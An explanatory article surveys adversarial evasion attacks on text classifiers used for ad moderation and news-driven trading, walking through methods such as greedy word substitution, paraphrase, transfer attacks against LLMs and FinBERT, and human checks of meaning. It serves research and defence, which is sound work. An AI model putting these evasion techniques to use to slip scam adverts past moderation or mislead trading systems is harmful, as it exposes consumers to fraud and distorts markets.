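# Adversarial manipulation of content classifiers on financial and news platforms

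## What do content classifiers on financial and news platforms do, and what counts as manipulating them?

A content classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, usually by computing a score for each. Advertising platforms use classifiers to keep out prohibited promotions, news services can use them to separate paid material from reporting, and trading firms use them to turn headlines into signals to buy or sell. The volume of material makes manual review largely impractical. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion adverts that year.

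Manipulating a classifier means deliberately altering a text so that the program misclassifies it but a human reader still understands it as the writer intended. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.

### Three sorting tasks

Some classifiers sort content by topic or type. An article about a retired teacher who doubled her savings with a new trading app could be a news report, a columnist's opinion or an advertorial (paid material in the form of a news article), and much of the wording might be the same in each case. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used a model that examined three frames of each video to separate adverts with the platform's own label, adverts that the creator had disclosed, and undisclosed adverts, which carry no label but show signs of selling such as a discount code. Commercial intent is harder to check than an on-screen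 label, and human annotators also found the videos hard to classify. The model named the advert's topic correctly in 74 of 78 videos on one count and in 63 of 74 on another.

Other classifiers judge sentiment, meaning whether a text is good or bad news for a particular company. Financial sentiment models, such as the widely studied FinBERT and FinGPT, label text as positive, negative or neutral. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) cites the headline "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion", which is good news for the chip maker Nvidia. But the article also reported a 1% fall in Microsoft's shares, so it was mildly bad news for Microsoft. A program that scores only the headline will miss that.

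Compliance means that the rules permit a promotion or product, which often cannot be determined from the text alone. For example, Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* requires the company's prior written permission for adverts for cryptocurrency trading platforms, so the same wording may be acceptable from one advertiser and prohibited from another.

The law on investment adverts has the same feature. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, defines a *financial promotion* in its glossary as, at its core, "an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity" that someone communicates in the course of business. The FCA explains elsewhere in its handbook that section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act forbids unauthorised persons to communicate such promotions, though exemptions exist.

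Under the FCA's guidance, *PERG 8.4 Invitation or inducement*, a text is an inducement if a reasonable observer, taking account of all the circumstances, would think that the communicator meant to persuade or incite the recipient to invest, and would regard the communication as an attempt to do so. A bare list of share prices is not an inducement, but it may become one if it includes wording that urges readers to contact a firm and buy. An advert that presents someone as an expert in investment management is only an inducement to get in touch, whereas one that tells readers to invest in securities to make their fortune, and offers the means, is a financial promotion. In journalism, an objective assessment of a company is not an inducement, but a recommendation to buy its shares probably is. A statement that the text is not an invitation counts as evidence that it isn't one, unless the rest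 of the text suggests otherwise. A classifier has to approximate this judgement from words and pictures, usually with some information about the sender.

### One advert through moderation

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has an advertising policy category for inducements such as an offer of "insider info" on a share. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists this category among five recent additions to the company's advertising rules. At Meta, automated review begins before an advert runs and usually takes less than 24 hours. It may cover the advert's text, images, video and targeting, and the web page the advert links to.

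The central step is a score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, put it formally: given a piece of content and a policy, the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy, and the system flags the content if

probability of violation ≥ τ,

where τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the decision threshold. Engineers choose τ on examples with known labels so as to meet a target for errors or costs. If the advert scores 0.62, a platform with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a platform with a threshold of 0.9 lets it run. A harmful text that gets through is a false negative; an acceptable text that the system wrongly flags is a false positive. Raising the threshold trades false positives for false negatives. It follows that an adversarial example does not have to look innocent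 to the classifier. It only has to score below τ.

Adjusting the threshold gives less fine control when a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues found that the model's scores then pile up near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually already determined the verdict. They spread the scores out again by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the resulting scores.

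Most platforms run classifiers in a cascade that includes human review at some stage. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest with this typical structure, though it looks for low-quality content rather than financial fraud in particular. Smaller models decide the easy cases. A larger model scores the rest, automatically passes items below a threshold and sends the others to human reviewers. In production, it passed 42% of these harder items without review, compared with 20% under the previous system. It also passed an estimated 13% or so of the harder items that were in fact low quality.

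That rate is an estimate because reviewers see the escalated items by default but only an audit sample of the items that pass. Gao and colleagues correct for this by weighting each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-fifty chance counts fifty times. If a text evades the classifier by scoring low, usually nobody reviews it and the mistake goes unrecorded. The Pinterest team warns that retraining on the reviewed items alone can then deepen this blind spot. Google's statement that it stopped over 99% of its 8.3 billion bad adverts before anyone saw them calls for the same caution, because the 8.3 billion includes only the adverts that Google caught.

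Platforms differ in which cases they give to human reviewers. At Tencent an initial check rejects some adverts outright, the model judges the others, and reviewers then check a sample before the final decision to publish or reject. In *RAVEN* (2025), a system for video adverts, people review random samples of adverts already on the platform and decide appeals from advertisers. Meta says in *How review teams work* that it sends posts to specialists when its technology gives an uncertain result, for instance about bullying. It ranks the waiting cases by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations, and uses the reviewers' decisions to train the classifier further.

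If Meta rejects the advert, our advertiser can request another review or submit an edited version, which the system treats as new. Honest businesses need that route because false positives are common enough to matter. Google reports that wrongful suspensions of advertisers fell by 80% in 2025, but it gives no count, so we can't tell how many remain. Platforms can also consider more than wording. In *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*, Google vice-president Keerat Sharma lists the account's age, behavioural signals and patterns across campaigns, none of which changes when someone rewrites a sentence.

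### One headline through a trading system

Trading firms do not publish their designs, so the best available guide is the system that Rizvani and colleagues built for their experiments. It trades ten large American stocks and makes at most one decision per stock per day.

The system uses a language model to match each headline to a company in the portfolio and discards headlines that match none. FinBERT then gives each remaining headline a sentiment score between −1 and 1. On 1 August 2024, the system matched eight of nine headlines about Nvidia to the company. Their scores ranged from −0.29 to 0.90, with a mean of about 0.45. The system then averages the daily means over seven days, so this day contributes about 0.06 to the smoothed score.

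Meanwhile a second model, a neural network for sequences, forecasts tomorrow's price from the last 50 days of market data. The system combines the two:

signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × smoothed sentiment, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The system buys if the signal exceeds a positive threshold, sells short (a bet on a falling price) if the signal falls below the matching negative threshold, and otherwise holds cash. The order executes when the market next opens, and no person checks the headline at any stage. That is the main difference from moderation, where a doubtful score can lead to human review.

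The number of firms that trade this way is uncertain. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 practitioners, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds, and about seven in ten said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. The respondents were a convenience sample drawn from 83 invitations, so their answers support little beyond the claim that the practice exists.

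### What manipulation is, and what it is not

In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls attacks on a finished model "evasion". The attacker modifies an input so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For text, "similar" means that a reader understands both versions in much the same way. Corrupting a model's training data is a different attack, called "poisoning", and is not covered here.

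Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the training data and architecture. Few outsiders have that, and NIST says such attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and instead observes outputs or practises on a substitute model. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. Many real situations fall between the two, so a high success rate in a white-box test does not carry over directly to a live platform.

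Several other things produce the same visible result, a bad advert on the screen or a bad trade, without any manipulation of a classifier.

The simplest form of manipulation is a false report. In 2000 a fake press release announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Rizvani and colleagues rightly cite both incidents as evidence that financial news is open to tampering, but a program that labelled either text as bad news would have labelled it correctly, even though the reported events were false. They also quote earlier work by Boucher and colleagues, which raises the possibility that a company might mask negative information in its filings so that analysts' search engines fail to pick it up. In that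 case the filing contains true information and the software makes the error.

Classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is manipulating them. In the trading experiments, the system built on FinBERT matched only about 90% of unaltered headlines to the right company. At Pinterest, an automated module sorts the false negatives found by audit according to cause, such as badly calibrated scores, misperception by the model or ambiguity in the policy itself. In a laboratory, researchers can easily tell such errors from manipulation by comparing the labels a text receives before and after it is changed. On a live platform, usually only one version exists, so an odd phrase may or may not be a deliberate disguise, and counting missed adverts cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary error.

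Sometimes the score is right but the platform does not act on it. The 2025 articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* draw on internal documents from Meta. Before each advertising auction, the company's systems estimated the probability that the advertiser was engaged in fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when the estimate reached at least 95%, and charged likely scammers below that level higher prices instead. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders more than 500 times. If a fraudster scores 90% and the advert runs, the classifier has correctly identified a likely fraud, and the fraudster did not need to disguise the advert's wording. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents give a selective view, and that the higher prices reduced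 reports of scams in testing. A higher threshold for action also makes manipulation easier, because an attacker can stay below it with less effort.

The rules can have gaps as well. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The others, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have allowed them, so the appearance of a scam advert is weak evidence that someone fooled a classifier. Scam adverts can also appear because platforms do not always vet adverts or advertisers thoroughly, as the US Federal Trade Commission told consumers in *Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?* (2026).

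### Who might gain

Fraudsters have the most obvious motive, since a false negative lets an investment scam reach the public. Sellers of restricted goods, such as prescription drugs or tobacco, also want classifiers to miss their adverts. Some evidence from practice supports both motives. Ji and colleagues write that advertisers use disguised wording and blurred images to get past filters, and Google says it designs its models to catch adverts built to evade detection.

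A company managing its image might want software to score its reports more favorably than the contents deserve. Traders might want to push other firms' algorithms into buying or selling so they can profit from the price movement, or to make a rival's system less profitable. The evidence about these traders is weaker. Of the 27 practitioners surveyed by Rizvani and colleagues, a third thought it very realistic that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and more than half thought it somewhat realistic. These are opinions about a risk, and the survey question would cover ordinary lies as well as adversarial examples.

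## Why can a change of wording alter the category when the meaning stays the same?

A classifier learns statistical links between wording and categories from texts that people have already labelled. Business stories use words such as "shares" and "profit" more often than sports reports do, so training gives those words more weight in the Business score. Two headlines with the same meaning can therefore receive different scores if their wording differs. If one score is above the decision threshold and the other is below it, the classifier puts the headlines in different categories. A change of label without a change of meaning is called over-sensitivity.

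Some of the links that classifiers learn between words and categories are crude. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers built on BERT, the language model that also underlies FinBERT. In tests on AG News, a collection of news items sorted into world, sport, business, and science and technology, inserting the single word "online" moved a business story into the technology category in many cases. The team also estimated, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the share of correctly classified sentences whose label would change if that word replaced another. For 95% of words, the share was at least 6.5%. This suggests that almost any word can change the label of some sentences, but it does not measure how often an attack would work in practice, because many of the altered sentences would be nonsense.

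### A worked example

Take an invented headline, "Chipmaker shares climb after profit report", and a linear model that scores it for Business. The model adds up a weight for each word and a fixed number called the bias. Suppose that "shares" has a weight of 1.4, "profit" 1.2 and "climb" 0.3, that the other words count for nothing, and that the bias is −1.5. The total is

1.4 + 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.4.

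The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a probability of 0.80. This is above the decision threshold of 0.5, so the model classifies the headline as Business.

Now change "profit" to "results", which has a weight of only 0.1, and then "shares" to "stock", which has a weight of 0.5.

| Headline | Total | Probability of Business |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker shares climb after profit report | 1.4 | 0.80 |
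| Chipmaker shares climb after results report | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Chipmaker stock climb after results report | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The second change flips the label, although the headline is still clearly about business. If the platform acted only on scores above 0.6, the first change would have been enough to stop it from acting.

The edit changes some of the meaning. "Stock climb" is poor grammar, and "results" can be good or bad, so the reader no longer learns that the company made a profit. This hardly matters for a topic classifier, because the correct label is still Business. But the word "profit" was part of the good news, so a financial sentiment model might be right to give the edited text a lower score. The same edit can therefore be an adversarial example for one task and an ordinary change of content for another.

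### The attacker's problem

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to a text x. The attacker looks for a new text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ m and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Here d counts the edits, m is the maximum number of edits, S measures similarity of meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. An attacker who needs a particular label t, such as "news" for a paid article, replaces the first condition with f(x′) = t.

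Researchers often set the edit budget as a share of the words. The headline has six words, so a budget of 20% allows one change, and the attack fails. A budget of 40% allows two, and the attack succeeds. Published experiments have used both budgets, so two studies of the same classifier can report quite different success rates simply because their budgets differ.

Finding the best set of edits is hard because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each of the six words could be kept or replaced with one of four others, the headline would have 5⁶ = 15,625 versions, and a 30-word sentence would have about 10²¹. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

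Most attacks instead use greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that lowers the score most. In the example, changing "results" lowers the total by 1.1 and changing "stock" lowers it by 0.9, so greedy search starts with "results". A linear model adds its weights independently, so greedy search finds the best answer. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so greedy search can miss a good combination. Lei and colleagues showed that for two simplified kinds of network, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the attacker's chosen label. Their proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an edit helps less when the attacker has already made others. It also relies on restrictive conditions, such as a recurrent network having a single hidden unit, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the much larger models that companies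 use.

Trying every replacement for every word is still slow, so many attacks first estimate each word's importance. A black-box attacker can delete each word in turn and observe how far the score falls. The probability drops from 0.80 to 0.50 without "shares", to 0.55 without "profit" and to 0.75 without "climb". Deletion ranks "shares" first, but the swap available for "profit" lowers the score more, so the most important word is not always the best one to replace. A white-box attacker can rank all the words in one calculation by using the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change with each word's numerical representation.

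Changing a few words fools a classifier far more often when the attacker chooses which words to change. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) changed a randomly chosen 10% of the words in film reviews and fooled sentiment classifiers less than 3% of the time. When they chose words by their importance to the classifier, they succeeded with 80% to 95% of reviews while changing about the same share of words or less. How well a classifier handles ordinary typing errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle deliberate ones.

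### Kinds of alteration

The smallest changes of wording are to individual characters. A misspelling can turn an important word into one that is missing from the model's dictionary, so the model loses information that a reader can easily recover. *HotFlip* (2017), which introduced an early white-box attack, found in its tests that character changes rarely altered a sentence's meaning for people, while word changes were much more likely to. But misspellings are visible, and a spelling checker can reverse many of them.

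Attackers usually change the wording by replacing a term with a synonym. They can take candidates from a thesaurus, from words with similar numerical representations, or from a language model that fills a gap in the sentence. None of these guarantees the same meaning. Li and colleagues point out that "worst" and "better" are close neighbours in some sets of word representations because they occur in similar contexts. A language model will likewise suggest words that fit the gap, including some that reverse the statement.

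An attacker can also leave the original wording alone and add text associated with another category. In the linear example, one extra word with a weight of −1.5 would bring the total to −0.1 and flip the label, even though "shares" and "profit" are still there. The word "online" worked this way on the business stories. Added text may leave every original claim intact but still distract the reader or change the emphasis.

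Paraphrase rewrites whole sentences, which gives the attacker many more options. Lei and colleagues combined it with word replacement to attack classifiers for fake news, spam and reviews. Changing 10% of the words fooled the review classifier about 5% of the time, but first paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences raised the rate to almost 60%. On the fake-news task, the two methods together cut one classifier's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5%. The human check was weak. As a group, the five participants labeled only half of the altered news articles correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers report similar performance on the originals, which suggests that people could not tell real news from fake by reading alone.

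The last family exploits differences between what people see and what software reads. Layout and emphasis can carry meaning that is lost when a program reduces a page to a sequence of text. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen moderation systems and found that people recognised more than 86% of the harmful messages, while the systems detected fewer than 1%.

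The limits on an attacker depend on who will read the altered text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish four limits: the text may have to keep its meaning, be grammatical, change few of the original's characters, and avoid looking suspicious. Someone who downloads a pirated document may not mind obvious alterations. An investment advert has to look trustworthy, so clumsy wording drives customers away. A headline aimed at a fully automatic trading system may not need to convince anyone, as long as a news service carries it.

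### From early attacks to language models

The attacks of 2017 and 2018 established that text classifiers were vulnerable, when many were small networks trained for a single task. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a network that read AG News items character by character and classified about 90% of them correctly. Changing five characters chosen by greedy search was enough to reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, while people classified the altered items about as accurately as before. When the same team changed words in film reviews, human accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points with one of its two methods and 7.5 with the other. The team drew replacements from the 500 most common words and did not require synonyms, so a replacement could change the meaning, as when "worst" replaced "subtle" in one review.

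TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues, extended the threat to commercial services. It combined four kinds of character change with synonym replacement and required a similarity score of at least 0.8. On long film reviews, it changed the classifications of ten sentiment services and models between 65.7% and 100% of the time, including 100% for Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70.1% for Google's. It altered 1.2% of the words in the attack on Amazon's service. The team reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version. These figures are for products from 2018 and should not be treated as success rates against the same companies' current services.

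TextBugger could query each service and use the results to adjust its text. A platform can limit or monitor such queries, so the more worrying possibility is transfer, in which a text altered to fool one model also fools another. Transfer was moderate in 2018, when reviews that the team had altered to fool its own models also fooled the outside services and models between 14.5% and 39.5% of the time.

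*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raised those rates considerably. Its method develops altered texts using four substitute models and varies the weight given to each, so that the texts do not exploit the quirks of a single model. It then gives priority to candidates that still score low when nearby words change, on the theory that these are more likely to work on an unfamiliar model. Finally, it submits up to ten candidates to the real target. The attack counts as successful if any of them produces a wrong label for a text that the target originally labelled correctly.

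| Target | News topics (AG News) | Business reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

On a sample of 100 reviews, the method also fooled Alibaba's cloud service 64.1% of the time and Google's 75.3%.

The language models were harder to fool than BERT, especially on news topics, but texts produced with smaller, older substitutes still fooled them. Counting an attack as successful if any of ten candidates works makes it look more effective. A rate of 32.3% for GPT-3.5 is compatible with an average success rate per candidate between about 3% and 32%, depending on how often several candidates worked on the same text. An advertiser with many accounts may well have ten attempts, while a company that publishes one annual report has one. The main results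 also include no ratings by human readers. All three language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It may be more relevant to the small, cheap classifiers that platforms still use for most of their decisions.

Adversarial examples can also appear to transfer poorly because the second classifier already misses most of the toxic text. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), examples that fooled BERT-type toxicity classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation model, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the time on one dataset. But Llama Guard's categories did not cover most of the rude comments in that dataset, and it detected only about 6.5% of the toxic ones before the attack, so there were few correct detections to reverse. On a second dataset, of hate speech, which its categories do cover, the transfer rate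 was 8% to 15% overall and 31% to 42% for the toxic texts alone.

Early attack programs swapped words from a fixed list, but a language model can follow instructions to rewrite a passage fluently. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3 both as the classifier and as the program that rewrites texts to evade it, for tasks that included spam and fake news. Fluent rewriting removes some of the awkwardness that gave older attacks away, but the text can more easily drift from the original claim, and readers can't tell from the smooth wording that the meaning has changed.

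### How often does the meaning survive?

An attack's success rate is only informative if the altered texts still mean what the originals meant. Checking thousands of texts by hand is expensive, so most attacks use an automatic similarity score. A program converts each text into a list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where a value near 1 indicates similar content. But two texts that share 29 of their 30 words will usually score near 1, even if the remaining word changes the meaning.

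The best-known example is TextFooler, a synonym-replacement attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). For that paper, people compared altered sentences with the originals and rated them as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The ratings averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a second task, so the changes seem to have mostly preserved the meaning.

Morris and colleagues pointed out that people may call two passages similar just because few words differ, so they asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In one case the attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems a fair reading of the altered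 wording.

The team then raised the required similarity for each replacement word from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Readers now agreed on average that the meaning stayed the same. The success rate on three collections of reviews fell from 85.0–93.2% to 5.3–13.9%. Most of the drop came from the word-similarity requirement. When the researchers removed it and kept the other two constraints, the rate rose to 52.9–87.1%.

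Results for news topics, from the AG News dataset, are similar. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on news and reviews and had people judge individual word replacements in context. For TextFooler, only 24% of replacements scored above "somewhat agree" when people rated whether the meaning was preserved. If an attack is valid only when every replacement is, and each has a 24% chance, an attack with two replacements has about a 6% chance of being valid and one with three about 1%. After accounting for how many words each attack usually changed, the team estimated that between 96% and 99% of the "successful" attacks did not preserve meaning. TextFooler had fooled the news classifier on 85% of the texts. If about 4% of those successes were valid, it produced a valid attack for roughly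 three or four texts in a hundred.

This estimate is probably too harsh for topic classification. A reader will still correctly classify a business story that has one badly chosen word. The calculation also discards faulty attacks without letting the program search for better ones. Morris and colleagues did repeat the search under their stricter rules, which may partly explain why they found more valid attacks.

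Hauser and colleagues also found that a high automatic score guarantees little. The BAE attack required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, much stricter than most, yet people rated its replacements in context at an average of 1.85 out of 7, the lowest of the four attacks. Across all the attacks, higher automatic scores went with better human ratings, so the scores are useful, but the usual cut-offs are too low.

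In the largest human study here, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews of films and businesses. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine word-based attacks that had fooled a classifier. The participants decided whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

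| | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Participants suspected computer alteration | 21.43% | 60.33% |

Participants mislabelled about 28% of the altered texts, but they also mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. The results varied widely by attack. People chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time for two of the attacks, including BAE, which is barely above chance. They could usually still tell the verdict of TextFooler's reviews, labelling 85.9% correctly, which was not significantly different from the originals. However, they suspected that 61.5% of TextFooler's texts had been altered.

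The study probably overstates how suspicious an ordinary reader would be, since participants read an explanation of computer alteration at the start and half of the reviews in the first part were altered. It also covers only reviews of up to 50 words, and readers of financial news might be more or less alert to odd phrasing. It is still better evidence than the small checks that usually accompany a new attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that most earlier studies of this kind used ten participants or fewer.

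TextBugger is an exception, with a much more favourable result. Its 297 participants correctly labelled 94.9% of altered texts, against 95.5% of originals. The two findings are compatible because TextBugger relied mainly on character changes, which readers can repair, while the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested replaced whole words. TextBugger's participants also noticed about 30% of the errors the attack introduced, so its texts were readable but visibly altered in places.

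An attack's success rate depends on the rules for its search as well as on how preserved meaning is tested. For TextFooler against BERT on AG News, Hauser and colleagues report 85.0% and Xu and colleagues 65.2%, while Liu, Xu and colleagues, who allowed 100 queries per text, report 18.8%. A success rate reported without the edit limit, the number of attempts and the human check is very weak evidence of how vulnerable a classifier is.

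Valid adversarial examples need not be rare. In the experiments in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in a text while watching how a sentiment classifier responded, and they produced a substantial number of examples that fooled it and kept the meaning. These examples read no more naturally than those from the best algorithms, but people needed far less computation to find them. An advertiser who edits and resubmits a rejected advert is in a similar position, although the platform may take up to a day to reply and usually gives a verdict without a score.

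## How often do financial sentiment models misread reworded statements?

In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to reword bad news about companies so that dictionary-based sentiment scoring would misjudge it. The sentences came from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of statements from financial news that sixteen people with financial expertise labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The working paper reports that the rewording succeeded for close to 99% of the negative sentences.

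A dictionary method keeps lists of positive and negative words and counts how many of each a text contains. One simple version is

score = (positive words − negative words) / all words.

The invented sentence "The company made a heavy loss as demand weakened" scores −2/9, or −0.22, if "loss" and "weakened" are on the negative list. If it is reworded as "The company spent far more than it earned as customers bought less", the score can rise to 0 because none of these words need be on either list, although no reader would think the news had improved. Leippold notes that finance researchers still use dictionaries widely because they seem transparent. Anyone can see which words produced a score, so an attacker knows which ones to avoid.

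Sentiment dictionaries often misclassify financial statements even before anyone rewords them. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested three dictionaries on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences with unanimous labels, and the dictionaries classified between 54.3% and 64.3% correctly. About 61% of those sentences are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have done about as well.

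Leippold's working paper reported that context-aware methods such as FinBERT "remain robust" to rewordings generated with GPT-3 to mislead keyword methods. FinBERT represents each word in relation to the words around it. *Large language models in finance* (2025) gives the headline "Apple reports record revenue despite concerns over supply chain disruptions". A dictionary may count "concerns" and "disruptions" and label the headline negative, while FinBERT can give "record revenue" more weight than the clause after "despite". However, Leippold's result does not show how FinBERT would handle rewordings designed to mislead it, because a sentence that avoids a word list may still contain the cues FinBERT uses.

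### Rewordings aimed at FinBERT and FinGPT

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) ran that test on FinBERT and FinGPT, an open-source model that adapts a general-purpose language model to finance. They used PhraseBank and two other public collections: Twitter Financial News Sentiment, a set of short, often informal posts, and SEntFiN, a set of news texts with a label for each company mentioned.

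The newsletter writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure in a review of the published article. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence that are meant to keep its facts and meaning. The method then ranks them by a ratio:

ratio = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the target model.

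Each similarity score compares a model's embeddings (numerical representations) of the original statement and its paraphrase. If GPT-4o, the stronger model, gives a score of 0.95 and FinBERT, the target, gives 0.60, the ratio is 1.58. If FinBERT gave 0.90, the ratio would be only 1.06. A high ratio identifies a paraphrase that GPT-4o scores as much closer to the original than FinBERT does. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is the same, and the method tries at most the three best candidates.

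The working paper and Can Türetken's 2024 master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, call this attack white-box, while the review calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. White-box is the better description because computing the ratio requires the target model's own embeddings, which a service that returns only a label does not reveal. The attack still needs less information than most white-box methods, since it works without gradients or correct labels. Anyone can download FinBERT and FinGPT and get their embeddings. To attack a trading firm's private model, an attacker would have to compute the ratio on a substitute and hope that the paraphrase also fools the private model, which these experiments did not test.

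The review gives these results:

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PhraseBank, original wording | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on PhraseBank, reworded | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, Twitter collection | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

The figures are second-hand but consistent with one another. Bisharat and Hean also measured 97.2% for FinBERT on the unanimous PhraseBank sentences, as did *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026). If a model that is right 97.2% of the time changes 30% of its labels, its accuracy must fall to between about 67% and 73%, depending on how many changes correct earlier mistakes. FinBERT's 71.0% is within that range, and FinGPT's 78.5% passes the same check. In *tripping up sentiment indicators*, a second newsletter, klementoninvesting, gives rougher figures, with about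 40% of labels changed and accuracy down by about 20%.

These rates probably overstate how often ordinary rewording misleads the models, because the method searches 25 paraphrases for the one that misleads them most. FinBERT's developers also trained it on PhraseBank, so its 97.2% is largely a score on sentences from its training data, and part of the fall reflects the change from that wording. The models changed even more of their labels on the other two collections, which the review describes as outside the training data, so this overlap can't explain those results.

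The check on meaning is also imperfect, since GPT-4o both wrote and approved the paraphrases. In *FinSentLLM* (2025), the smaller GPT-4o mini matched the human labels on 83% to 95% of original PhraseBank sentences, depending on the subset. If GPT-4o makes similar mistakes, it will sometimes approve a paraphrase that changes the sentiment, in which case the target's new label may be correct.

Swapping single words seems to do much less damage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* that TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, fooled FinBERT in only 6% to 9% of cases on three collections of financial text.

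### Three weaknesses

According to the review, Leippold and Turetken found that both models depend heavily on directional words such as "rose" and "fell". In an invented example, "Profit rose to €12 million from €10 million" could be reworded as "Against €10 million a year earlier, profit reached €12 million". The new version still describes a rise, but the reader has to compare the figures, and the models tend to miss the comparison. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Sinha and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced PhraseBank, treats a bare statement that profit was €0.3 million as neutral, so a paraphrase that dropped the comparison with the earlier figure would deserve a neutral label.

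A lack of directional words cannot explain every error, though. In the review's opening example, a model may wrongly label "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" as neutral, even though the sentence contains both "increased" and "up".

Shrinking losses cause a more serious error. When a paraphrase replaced "narrowed" with "fell" or "dropped" in a statement about a net loss, FinBERT changed its label from positive to negative. The direction of a change is only half of the information here. Give profit a value of +1 and loss or cost a value of −1, and give a rise +1 and a fall −1. The sentiment is the product of the two:

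| Statement | Correct label | Label from the verb alone |
|---|---|---|
| Profit rose | positive | positive |
| Profit fell | negative | negative |
| Loss rose | negative | positive |
| Loss fell | positive | negative |

A program that used only the verb would get both statements about losses wrong, but it could still do well on a test made up mostly of sentences about profits and sales. Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Automatic Construction of Context-Aware Sentiment Lexicon in the Financial Domain* (2021) presents a dictionary based on how 31 directional words interact with the terms they describe. Its examples include falling unit costs and a growing operating loss.

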